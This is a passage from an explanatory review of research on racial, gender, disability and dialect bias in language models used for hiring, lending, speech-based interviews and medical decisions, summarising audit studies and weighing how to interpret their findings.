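Those models have all been superseded, but newer ones show the same pattern. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, between January and March 2026. Each model read 15 short self-introductions in both dialects and answered yes or no to questions about the writer. All 19 rated the writers of African American English as less hireable, and the share of "yes" answers was 30 percentage points lower on average. The difference was statistically significant in 14 models.

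In a separate experiment, Törnberg changed only the names in short biographies, and hireability ratings moved in the opposite direction. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names. The average increase was 3 points for Black names and nearly 8 points for Arab names. Yet 18 of the 19 models also rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. An auditor who swapped names and checked only hireability would have concluded that these models favoured Black applicants.

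The 30-point drop probably overstates what most applicants would face. Törnberg added dialect features to the texts systematically, so they may be denser than in ordinary writing, and few people write a job application the way they write to friends. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues asked three models, two of which Törnberg also tested, to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. Tweets in African American English again received lower ratings. The difference grew when a model saw both versions together, as it might when ranking candidates.

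### Résumés with the names removed

Many employers remove names from résumés before screening so that nobody can use them to discriminate. Whether this works with a language model depends on how much the model can infer about the applicant's group from the rest of the résumé.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. Language models then guessed each candidate's ethnicity and gender, and the researchers scored the guesses with F1, a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 when every guess is right. The models scored at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender. Gemini 3 Flash could infer ethnicity from the listed languages alone. Its guesses of gender improved as details were added,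 scoring 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

Across 18 models, résumés with Chinese or White male markers generally did best, and those with Malay or Indian female markers tended to do worst. When a model compared each résumé with a version that had no markers, the win rates of the best and worst groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points on average. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical markers, so real résumés would usually give weaker signals.

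An employer could delete the line that lists languages. Tan and colleagues always removed that line last, so their experiment couldn't show how much the other details reveal without it. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested this with 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language. The versions differed only in a few sentences about community work and interests. Nine models identified the intended background about 76% of the time. They were right every time when the sentences were explicit, but with the faintest hints the rate ranged from 9% to 69% across models.

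Any common difference in scores between minority and Anglo applicants was under 0.13 points out of 100. Most of the models shortlisted everybody, so there was no difference in shortlisting to measure. When Chen and Xiao forced the models to choose between two résumés, the impact ratio was an alarming 0.39. But the models had mostly been picking whichever résumé came first, and the gap disappeared once ties were allowed.

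The two studies differed in country, models and cues, so it is hard to tell why only one found unequal outcomes. Language may be part of the reason. When Tan and colleagues varied only the stated language, the Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models they tested.

A model can also add a cue that the applicant never supplied. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) gave several models 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company, paired each with 40 names, and had the models write the résumés. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple word-counting classifier still correctly identified the deleted name as a man's or a woman's in 82.5% of ChatGPT's résumés and 87.7% of Gemini's, where guessing would give 50%. The main cue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models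 used more for women. The résumés showed almost no sign of whether the name had been German or Turkish. An applicant who asks a chatbot to polish a résumé could therefore reveal her sex in a "blind" process without noticing.

Blind screening removes only one of many cues to an applicant's group. Software can find names and languages because they usually have their own fields, but hobbies and community work are spread through sentences, and cutting those sentences also discards evidence that some applicants would want an employer to see. People can also infer an applicant's group from these cues, and the 32 volunteers in the Singapore study did so nearly perfectly once they had seen all the markers. Redaction can help, but an employer cannot assume that it prevents a model from inferring race or sex from a nameless résumé.

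### Associations that do not reach the decision

A model that recognises a person's group does not necessarily treat that person differently. Abdullah X (2026) tested this in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* using Chilean surnames, some of which Chileans associate with the upper class. Given only a surname, eight models first divided 100 points among possible answers about the person's school or university. They then scored detailed profiles for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, with the same evidence under different surnames.

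All eight models gave elite surnames more high-status points than common ones. The difference was clear in seven and reached 62 points in Gemini 3.6 Flash. Rare surnames with no elite reputation didn't have the same effect, so the models were responding to more than rarity. Yet in the decisions, Gemini's scores for elite and common surnames were practically equal. Five of the eight models met the study's preset standard for "no meaningful difference". Results for the other three were less certain, with at most a small advantage for elite names.

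Models with stronger associations were not reliably more biased in their decisions. The correlation was 0.20, but with only eight models, the true relationship could be much stronger or absent. The profiles also gave the models plenty of relevant evidence, and a surname might affect decisions more when a profile contains less.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) describes an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which the applications differed only by name. Its planned comparisons also showed no reliable differences between groups. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models cases of patients in pain and signalled race and sex either by a label or by a name alone. None of 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The models' pain ratings were precise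 enough to rule out a difference of more than one point out of ten. The results for opioid decisions were less precise, and an earlier round with four models could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points.

### What else a name signals

Names rarely differ only in the group they signal, although audits that swap names assume they do. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested favoured more popular names, names associated with older generations, female names and stereotypically White names. If an auditor compares a common White name with an unusual Black one, part of the gap may come from the second name's rarity. Names also suggest education and income, and *AgentFairBench* (2026) notes that a Hispanic name may suggest that its bearer was born abroad.

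Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing names more carefully. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) started from full names that people had rated for race, gender, competence and hard work, and kept 40 whose average ratings for competence and hard work were almost the same across races. Using several names per group also helps, because with only one, researchers can't tell whether a model is reacting to the group or to that name.

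Matching names by the social class they suggest helps an audit isolate the effect of race, but the audit may then understate the disadvantage that a real applicant faces. An applicant called Lakisha is judged on whatever her name suggests about class as well as race.

A result for names also does not carry over to other cues. Tonneau and colleagues compared Black and White users in nine combinations of model and task. In eight of them, at least one cue produced a statistically significant gap favouring Black users and another produced one favouring White users. An audit using a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap in 32% of cases. Names rarely disagreed with the majority, but dialect did in six of the nine combinations.

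## How training turns group cues into different decisions

Developers train language models in two stages, and either one could make a group cue change a decision. In the first, the model learns to predict text and picks up associations, such as the one between "Emily" and "she". If the training text links a group with crime, poverty or low-paid work, that link can affect how the model judges a person. This stage produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions.

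In post-training, the next stage, the developer shows the model examples of good answers and often adjusts it further towards the answers that people prefer. Some examples teach norms about race, sex or disability. These could remove a bias that the model learned from its original text, hide it, or overcorrect and create a bias in the other direction. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, suggests but does not test several ways this stage could add an unintended preference. The people who write the examples may share an outlook, their guidelines may favour one, or an older model with the preference may generate the examples.

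Researchers can separate the effects of pretraining and post-training by giving the same applications to a base model and to the post-trained model built from it. Both learned from the same original text, so any systematic difference between their decisions must come from post-training. The method works only when a developer has published both versions, which rules out GPT-5 and Gemini.

### Before and after post-training

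The largest comparison of this kind is Wang, Shen and Thaler's *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026). It covers 29 models, 20 post-trained and 9 base. They include ten matched pairs, because two post-trained models share a base.

Wang and colleagues used US labour statistics on 177 occupations that make up nearly half of American employment. For each occupation they generated 100 candidates, drawing education, experience, grades and skills at random from realistic ranges. GPT-4o wrote the job descriptions in the résumés and was told to omit names, pronouns and other demographic references. The researchers then made eight versions of each résumé, one for every combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not. A block near the top stated all three attributes. Each model received a job's requirements and the résumés of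 two different candidates, and answered "1" or "2" to choose between them. Each model made 70,800 of these choices.

The two candidates differed in qualifications as well as group, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effects:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{choose } i)}{P(\text{choose } j)} = \sum_d \beta_d\,(d_i-d_j) + \delta\cdot(X_i-X_j) + \lambda\,(p_i-p_j)$$

Here $d_i$ is 1 if candidate $i$ belongs to group $d$ and 0 otherwise, $X_i$ lists the candidate's qualifications, and $p_i$ records which résumé came first. The coefficient $\beta_d$ measures the advantage of belonging to group $d$ when everything else is equal. For women in post-trained models it was 0.119, and $e^{0.119}$ is about 1.13, which gives the headline figure of 13%. A woman would be chosen over an equally qualified man about 53 times in 100.

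| Selected more or less often than otherwise identical people | Base models | Post-trained models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +3% | +13% | +4% |
| Black candidates, compared with White | +2% | +8% | −32% |
| Disabled candidates, compared with non-disabled | −3% | −6% | −41% |

All 20 post-trained models favoured women, and 18 favoured Black candidates. The models were less consistent on disability. The average penalty was 6%, but some models gave disabled candidates an advantage.

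The human figures come from a meta-analysis of 169 correspondence experiments in several countries between 2005 and 2020. Those experiments counted employers' replies to applications, whereas the models had to pick one of two people, so the sizes of the gaps are only roughly comparable. A large experiment on Fortune 500 companies found a penalty for Black applicants of about 9%, far below the 32% in the meta-analysis. The models' racial gap ran in the opposite direction from both figures.

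The base models already leaned slightly in the same direction as the post-trained ones. This does not fit well with the popular account that internet text teaches a model to prefer White men and post-training then reverses the preference. In the ten matched pairs, post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large, and the disability penalty two and a half times as large.

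Much of that growth occurred because post-training made the models more responsive to everything in an application. The base models chose almost at random, and qualifications explained practically none of their decisions. Post-training multiplied the weight on each qualification by between 3.4 and 4.5. Dividing each group's coefficient by the coefficient for a year of education adjusts for this. By that measure, the advantage for women rose only from 1.2 years of education to 1.3, and the disability penalty fell from 1.6 years to 0.9. Applicants would still face the larger absolute gap, because employers would not want a model that chooses at random. But "amplifies" in the title describes the absolute gap much better than it describes the weight of group membership relative to qualifications.

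The comparison also does not establish which part of post-training matters, because a model learns to follow instructions, answer in the right format and observe norms about discrimination during the same stage.

### Why disability differs

The post-trained models weighted the same general skills more heavily when a candidate was a woman, Black or disabled, rather than just adding a fixed bonus for each group. They also weighted work experience more heavily for women and Black candidates, but slightly less for disabled candidates.

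Some résumés listed no work experience, which also removed the candidate's general skills, since only the job descriptions mentioned them. On these résumés, the advantage for women fell from about 15% to 10%, and the penalty for disabled people rose from about 7% to 11%. The change for Black candidates was too small to distinguish from chance. Economists call it statistical discrimination when a decision-maker fills in missing facts about a person with beliefs about the group. If models do the same, disabled people looking for a first job would face the heaviest penalty.

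To look for a cause, Wang and colleagues examined Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample with fully public training data. About 110,000 of its 2.15 million post-training examples concern safety. Gender came up in 5.8% of these, race in 5.1% and disability in 4.6%. The gap between race and disability was wider among examples about how people perceive or treat a group, where disability appeared 33% less often than race, and among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, where it appeared 40% less often.

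The researchers also changed one label on a candidate, for example from non-disabled to disabled, and measured how far this moved the model's activations towards choosing that person. They then subtracted the base model's result from the post-trained model's. By the final layer, post-training had made the labels "female" and "Black" more favourable and the label "disabled" slightly less favourable.

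These findings are consistent with each other, but they do not prove that the shortage of examples caused the penalty. Wang and colleagues did not retrain a model with more examples about disability to see whether the penalty disappeared. The measurement at the final layer is also so close to the decision that it confirms the effect more than it explains it. Wang and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which could apply even if the examples were balanced. Norms about race and sex mostly require employers to ignore the label, but under disability law employers are also expected to make adjustments for the person. A model that has learned to ignore labels has not learned to take those adjustments into account.

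### Older and newer models

If post-training drives the gaps, they should change as developers revise their methods. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They ran a correspondence audit, asking each model whether to call candidates with distinctively Black or White names for a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings.

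GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, had a yes rate 2.12 percentage points higher for White names than for Black names, and 1.92 points higher for men than for women. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results were no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Of the 12 later models tested for gender, ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. OpenAI's models favoured White names in 2023 and Black names by 0.6 points in 2024, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no detectable racial gap in 2026.

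Gao and colleagues suggest that early post-training pushed models past neutrality and that improved post-training later brought them back. They tested no base models, so this remains a hypothesis. Their only older-generation model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was also unusual in approving 91% of candidates. Its gap between groups gives an impact ratio of about 0.98, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

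GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved differently in another experiment, which An, Huang and colleagues summarise in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). They had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100, and all five favoured women. Compared with a White man with the same qualifications, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a Black woman 0.38 points more, a White woman 0.22 more and a Black man 0.30 less. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, a Black man's chance of advancing would fall by 1.4 percentage points and a Black woman's would rise by 1.7.

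An audit that ignored sex would have missed most of the penalty for Black men, because with equal numbers of men and women, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average scores for Black and White candidates differ by only about 0.07 points. Most of the other models in the experiment also gave Black men lower scores. Wang and colleagues tested mostly newer models for an added effect of being both Black and male and found none. Newer training may have removed the penalty, or the penalty may come from names rather than stated labels.

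In *FAIRE* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024, marked down Black and Asian résumés, which also doesn't fit a clean reversal. Gao and colleagues, however, found no significant racial gap in the same Llama model. Other audits, such as *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), find only very small gaps by race or gender in current models. Newer models fairly consistently favor women across these hiring studies, but the racial reversal is less certain because there is so little evidence that older chat models favored White candidates.

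Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) found large gaps against Black men. People often cite it as evidence about models that give a verdict in words, but it tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. A search tool can then rank résumés by how closely their numbers match those of a job description.

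Wilson and Caliskan put 80 names on 554 résumés, ranked them against 571 job descriptions with three embedding models, and examined the top 10%. They ran 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation. Their later account, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), reports that White names did significantly better in 85% of the tests and Black names in 9%. Men's names did better in 52% and women's in 11%. Black men's names never did better than White men's.

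These percentages count tests, so they don't measure how much an applicant's chances changed. To reflect the US population, the researchers chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in written text as the Black names. They found that a name's frequency affected its ranking, so the results partly mix the effects of race and name frequency. The study is weak evidence about what chat models did in 2024, but it matters for employers who use this kind of search to build a shortlist. Training a chat model to follow certain norms may not change the embedding model that selects which files the chat model reads.

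### Lending

In mortgage experiments, gaps more often disadvantage Black applicants, including in post-trained models. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) varied only the applicant's race and credit score in 1,000 real loan applications. When the prompt stated that the applicant was Black, GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often than for an identical White applicant. Lowering a White applicant's credit score by 120 points had about the same effect. Seven other models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI showed similar patterns. In slides with the same title, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller gap of 1.3 percentage points with a weaker cue, when only the applicant's name signalled race.

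A lender would not normally tell a model an applicant's race, but it might well describe the applicant's neighbourhood. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested that cue with 8,373 loan applications that real lenders had denied, each from a neighbourhood with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The researchers made a second version of each application. They kept the borrower and loan the same but replaced the neighbourhood's minority percentage and relative income with those of a mostly White area in the same metropolitan region. The two areas had nearly equal relative incomes.

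Three of the four small open models denied the same applications significantly more often when they came from minority neighbourhoods. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap, averaging 12 percentage points across states and groups. In New York, it denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% of the same applications from White neighbourhoods.

In Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, the same Llama model had the strongest preference for Black names of all 14 models, so neither "pro-Black" nor "anti-Black" describes its behaviour across the two studies. The studies differed in both task and cue, so it is impossible to say which mattered more. The model may treat a neighbourhood as information about the property's value, and norms about treating people equally may have little effect on that judgement.

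The fourth model, Mistral 7B, made almost the same decisions for both kinds of neighbourhood, so a check of approval rates alone would have passed it. But its reasons for denial differed. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave "other" as the reason in 51.3% of denials, compared with 7.7% for the matched White neighbourhoods. Such a denial is harder for an applicant to dispute than one that cites income or debt.

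Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may be higher than they would be in real use. The public loan records contain no credit scores, so the models had less financial information than a lender would supply and may have relied more on the neighbourhood. The researchers also used a prompt format different from the one used in the models' training, and they tested no large commercial models.

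Other lending studies also show no single direction of bias. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) found racial gaps in open models from 2024. When the prompt gave only race and credit score, one Mistral model offered Black applicants with low scores higher interest rates but was more confident about approving them. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found no gap in mortgage decisions when they changed only the name, but the models still represented race internally, and strengthening that signal could reverse decisions.

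### Choosing between two people

Rozado's experiments cover a wider range of decisions. Twenty models chose between two people in 24 kinds of situation. Half of the situations gave the chosen person a benefit, such as a promotion, a mortgage or an organ transplant, and the other half imposed a harm, such as a layoff, an eviction or deportation. Rozado gave the model every pair of files twice, swapping the gender or ethnicity labels the second time.

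Women received 56.4% of the good outcomes. When Rozado removed the gender field but left the names, the figure fell to 54.1%. Men received 51.3% of the bad outcomes, nearly an even split. If the models simply rated women's files as stronger, women should have avoided layoffs and evictions by about the same margin as they won promotions and loans. The preference seems to apply mostly to benefits. The models showed no significant preference in the two medical scenarios, even though those also involved benefits.

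Differences by ethnicity were tiny, and they disappeared when names were the only cue. The order of the files mattered more than ethnicity. In the gender experiment, the person listed first received 57.2% of the good outcomes, so this arbitrary order had about as much influence as sex. Language models wrote every file, so the files may contain fewer subtle differences between people than real ones do.

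### Harm, correction or unlawful treatment

Rozado contrasts two ideas of fairness that lead to different views of these results. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people alike, regardless of their group. Group fairness allows different treatment when it makes outcomes more equal across groups.

On the first view, an advantage for women or Black applicants harms whoever loses the place. Gao and colleagues take this view, objecting to a preference in either direction. A man who misses an interview because of the word "male" on his file has lost it for a reason unrelated to the job, and other men's success elsewhere doesn't help him. The objection is stronger when the preference is widespread. Wang and colleagues point out that human discrimination is concentrated among a minority of employers, so a rejected applicant can hope for better from the next one. If most employers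 buy models with the same preference, the applicant will meet it repeatedly. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, which reports on later work by Gaebler and colleagues' team, warns against treating higher ratings for women and minorities as a "fairness fix", since they may be an overcorrection.

One argument for calling the advantage a correction is that applicants face discrimination elsewhere. If human employers reply to Black applicants a third less often than to equally qualified White ones, an 8% advantage at one stage of one employer's process would not come close to making up for it. Another argument is that the models' inference may be correct. Two identical résumés may not represent equal ability if one candidate had to overcome discrimination to earn the same grades and jobs. It would then be sound to give that candidate more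 credit for the same skills, which is part of what Wang and colleagues observed. They leave open whether the inference is accurate, and their experiment cannot settle it because the candidates were invented and have no job performance to check it against.

This argument fits race better than gender or disability. Employers in the human experiments already replied slightly more often to women, so there was little for a model to correct at that stage. Disabled applicants faced the largest penalty from employers, and the models also penalized them instead of favoring them.

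Title VII's ban on disparate treatment protects White people and men too, so a counterfactual gap in favour of Black applicants raises the same legal problem as a gap against them. Proving a case would be harder, because a difference of one or two percentage points across thousands of applications is weak evidence of why an employer rejected one person.

Even someone who supports correcting for disadvantage has reason to be uneasy about leaving it to a side effect of training. An employer who sets up a programme to help a disadvantaged group can explain whom it helps and why, and can end it when it is no longer needed. No employer chose the preferences in these models, and those preferences can change when a developer releases a new version. They can also differ between tasks, as with the Llama model that favoured Black names for jobs but turned down more loans in Black neighbourhoods.

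## Where a model is less accurate for some groups: dialect, accent and medicine

A language model can be less accurate for some people without favoring others, much as a face detector can miss a face without evaluating the person.

The problem most likely starts in the training data. A model that has seen few examples of how a group speaks, writes or describes its symptoms will make more mistakes with that group's language, and any score, summary or diagnosis based on those mistakes will be worse too. Much of the evidence for this gap in error rates comes from exam questions and medical cases, not from ratings of job applicants.

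### Questions asked in dialect

Dialect can act as a cue to a writer's race, but it can also make a model get the answer wrong. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave models about 1,200 questions on mathematics, programming, logic and planning, each in a standard English version and an African American English version. These are the scores when the models reasoned step by step before answering:

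| Model | Correct, standard English | Correct, African American English | Increase in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 34% |
| Qwen 3, larger | 92.3% | 87.9% | 57% |
| Qwen 3, smaller | 81.1% | 79.6% | 8% |
| Llama 3, larger | 73.7% | 69.3% | 17% |
| Llama 3, smaller | 55.9% | 50.2% | 13% |
| Gemma 3, larger | 66.7% | 65.1% | 5% |
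| Gemma 3, smaller | 63.9% | 59.7% | 12% |

All eight models also did worse in African American English when they answered without reasoning first. Better models did not reliably have smaller gaps. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by only about three percentage points, but it makes so few mistakes in standard English that this drop increased its number of wrong answers by a third. OpenAI has released stronger models since, but GPT-5.5 is too recent for old technology to explain the gap.

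Yang changed only the wording, as a correspondence audit would, but counted correct answers, so the result is a gap in error rates between dialects. The gap between Black and White users is probably smaller, since many Black Americans don't use the dialect when they type a question into software.

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports larger losses. The researchers took questions that three models had answered correctly in standard English and asked them again in other varieties of English. In African American English, the models got 5% to 14% of these questions wrong on a yes-or-no reading test and 8% to 16% wrong on a broad knowledge exam. The losses for Chicano English were smaller, at 3% to 6% and 5% to 11% on the same two tests. On an easier science test, losses in both varieties were below 2%.

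This method probably overstates the gap, because a model that guessed right the first time may guess wrong the second time even if the wording stays the same. It also leaves out every question that a model got right only in dialect.

### Where the mistakes enter

Yang looked for the cause at each stage of building a model. A language model first uses a program called a tokenizer to split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It may read "building" as one token but split "buildin'" into several. Across seven tokenizers, African American English took slightly more tokens per word on average. But when Yang forced nine small models to read one character at a time, the accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four. The splitting therefore can't explain much of the gap, at least when the model is in use.

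The probabilities the models learned matter more. During training, a developer scores a model by its loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Nine base models had an average loss about 0.56 higher on the African American English versions than on the standard English ones. Since $e^{-0.56}$ is about 0.57, the models typically gave the actual next token about 57% as much probability as in standard English. Scarce training examples of African American English would produce this pattern.

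Scarcity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Yang also added random typing errors to the standard English questions and translated the questions into other languages. These changes lowered the models' accuracy by 0.04 to 1.23 percentage points, while dialect lowered it by 3.09. Deleting about one letter in seven made the text harder to predict than dialect did, yet it reduced accuracy less. Perhaps models have learned to handle typing errors but not unfamiliar grammar. Some of the dialect versions may also have been less clear than the originals, since Yang checked that meaning was preserved in two other collections of text but not in these questions.

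Post-training doesn't seem to correct the problem. Developers often steer this stage with a reward model, a program that scores answers. Yang gave ten reward models the same problems and correct answers, wording each question in both dialects. Eight scored the two versions differently on average, but which dialect scored higher depended on the problem's subject. Yang trained no models, so the study can't show at which stage the gap arises or whether training on more dialect text would close it.

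A model that recognises a dialect may not handle it well. De Timmerman (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, used 100 excerpts from recorded conversations, whereas most earlier work used invented or stylised examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on identified features of the dialect very accurately (F1 score 0.91). But when it continued the conversations, it used less of the dialect than the speakers or the other two model set-ups tested. De Timmerman did not measure whether the models understood the speakers, so the size of the accuracy gap for ordinary speech remains uncertain.

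### Non-native English

People who learned English as a second language may face a similar disadvantage. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used a model to translate requests that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese, mostly for help with writing. The model translated each request into English at several levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of these translations to 34 open models, and another model rated the responses from 1 to 5.

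A marking scheme for English learners gave separate scores from 1 to 4 for aspects of fluency such as vocabulary, grammar and spelling. A one-point drop on one of these scores lowered the quality of the response by 0.04 to 0.14 points. Making a model ten times larger raised quality by about 0.21 points, and a writer who is weaker in several aspects at once could lose at least that much.

The models copied weaker organisation and plainer vocabulary into their responses, but generally not spelling and grammar mistakes. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter because her English is limited may therefore get a worse letter than a fluent writer would.

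This is closer to a counterfactual gap than an error-rate gap, because Zhou and colleagues varied the wording of a request and compared ratings rather than correct answers. The ratings correlated only moderately (0.55) with those of human judges. One of the fluency scores also measured how fully the writer had developed the request, and anyone would respond worse to a vague request. When the researchers compared requests with similar meanings, spelling and vocabulary still mattered, but better grammar was associated with lower quality, which is hard to explain. The study included recent models but no closed commercial systems.

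### Speech recognition in job interviews

A recorded interview adds another chance to misread someone, because software usually has to turn her speech into text before a model can rate it. The standard measure of its mistakes is

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{words replaced} + \text{words left out} + \text{words added}}{\text{words spoken}}$$

Gaebler's hiring experiment in Texas used transcripts of this kind. All eight versions of an application came from the same recording, so a bad transcript could lower all eight scores together without changing the counterfactual gap.

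In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint about such a system on behalf of D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman, against her employer, the financial software company Intuit, and HireVue, which supplied the interview software. The claims went to both state and federal agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025).

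D.K. had worked at Intuit for several years and alleges that she had good reviews and was qualified for the promotion she sought. Law and the Workplace's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool* (2025) summarises her account that Intuit scored candidates using a HireVue video interview, that parts of the audio had no subtitles, and that Intuit refused her request for captions written by a person. She says the automated feedback advised her to "practice active listening", and she did not get the promotion.

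The ACLU argues that the software probably transcribed her speech badly and scored her lower as a result. New England Biz Law Update (2025) reports that the complaint cites research in which speech recognition performed "ten times worse" for deaf and hard-of-hearing people and got about every other word wrong. Those figures imply a word error rate of about 50% for them and 5% for other speakers. The complaint also cites studies in which such software did worse for non-white speakers, including speakers of Indigenous English.

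HireVue denies the allegations. The research covers speech recognition in general, so it can't establish how accurately HireVue's product transcribed D.K.'s speech. Her lawyers make some of their claims "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for what a claimant believes but can't confirm firsthand. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, they claim that the system screened her out "or tended to". To settle the point, an investigator would need to compare her recording, transcript and score with those of other candidates.

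Other parts of the complaint don't depend on the transcript. Missing subtitles would put a deaf applicant at a disadvantage even if the software transcribed every word she said correctly. Public Justice, a legal organisation on D.K.'s side, also alleges that Intuit knew about the limits of speech recognition. The case is a claim that an error-rate gap harmed someone in actual use, but it doesn't document the size of that gap, and the published accounts don't establish that a language model produced the score.

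### Medicine

Doctors can often agree that a patient needed emergency care and that a model was wrong to tell her to wait, whereas hiring lacks such standards. Even so, most medical audits measure counterfactual gaps by changing only the description of the patient. If the description has no medical relevance, two different recommendations can't both be the best one, so a counterfactual gap implies that the model is wrong about at least one group but doesn't show which.

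A model's picture of who gets a disease could produce such mistakes. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, researchers had GPT-4 invent patients with 15 conditions. It made 90% of its heart-failure patients men, although the real share is about half. It overrepresented men in 14 of the 15 conditions, and the later GPT-4o did so in 11. By Bayes' rule,

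$$P(\text{disease}\mid\text{woman}) = \frac{P(\text{woman}\mid\text{disease})\;P(\text{disease})}{P(\text{woman})}$$

If a model used 10% as the share of heart-failure patients who are women, when the true figure is 50%, it would treat the disease as one fifth as common in women as it is. A woman would then need much stronger symptoms than a man to get the same diagnosis. This is only a possible mechanism, because a model that generates stereotyped patients doesn't necessarily diagnose real ones the same way. Both models are also now old.

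#### Emergency cases with different patients

In 2025 Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a counterfactual audit in *Nature Medicine*. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models decided how urgent each case was, which tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to order a mental-health assessment.

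The direction of the gap depended on the group and the decision. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that models more often sent Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessments. They more often recommended advanced scans for high-income patients and no further tests for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that models recommended mental-health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups at about six to seven times the comparison rate. Special instructions reduced the bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o.

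An earlier, smaller version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), tested nine models using 500 invented cases and 23 patient groups. All nine recommended mental-health assessments at significantly different rates for some groups. Seven models' recommendations differed between groups on treatment, four on tests and only two on urgency.

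On a scale from 0 (not urgent) to 1 (urgent), Black, homeless, Native American and transgender patients scored only 0.015 to 0.018 higher than patients with no stated background. On mental health, some differences were much larger. GPT-4o's score for homeless patients was 0.84 higher on a yes-or-no question, where the largest possible difference is 1.

More care is not always better. An unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks, and a patient with a broken wrist may reasonably resent being referred to a psychiatrist because she is bisexual. But some descriptions do matter medically. A doctor might admit homeless patients because they have no home to rest in, so part of the gap for them could reflect sound judgement. That defence is much weaker for race or sexual orientation, and it doesn't work at all for giving richer patients more scans.

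These models date from 2024. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with 100 invented cases, and the description of the patient again influenced recommendations.

#### Pain

Doctors in the United States give Black and Hispanic patients less pain treatment than White patients, so researchers have reason to suspect that models learned to do the same. Young and Matthews tested for this in November 2026 with GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models, among others. Their main evidence comes from 50 cases that a clinician wrote for an earlier dataset. They gave the models eight versions of each case, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. For each version, the models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to offer an opioid, and at what dose. The researchers then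 compared the answers for the other seven patients with those for the White man.

The results showed no sign of the human pattern. The largest difference in pain ratings on these cases was 0.17 points. The largest difference in offering an opioid was about 10 percentage points, and it favoured Black men. Six differences were statistically significant within a single model's results, though not across the whole study, and in all six Black patients received higher pain ratings or more opioids. Pain ratings were not consistently higher for women or for men.

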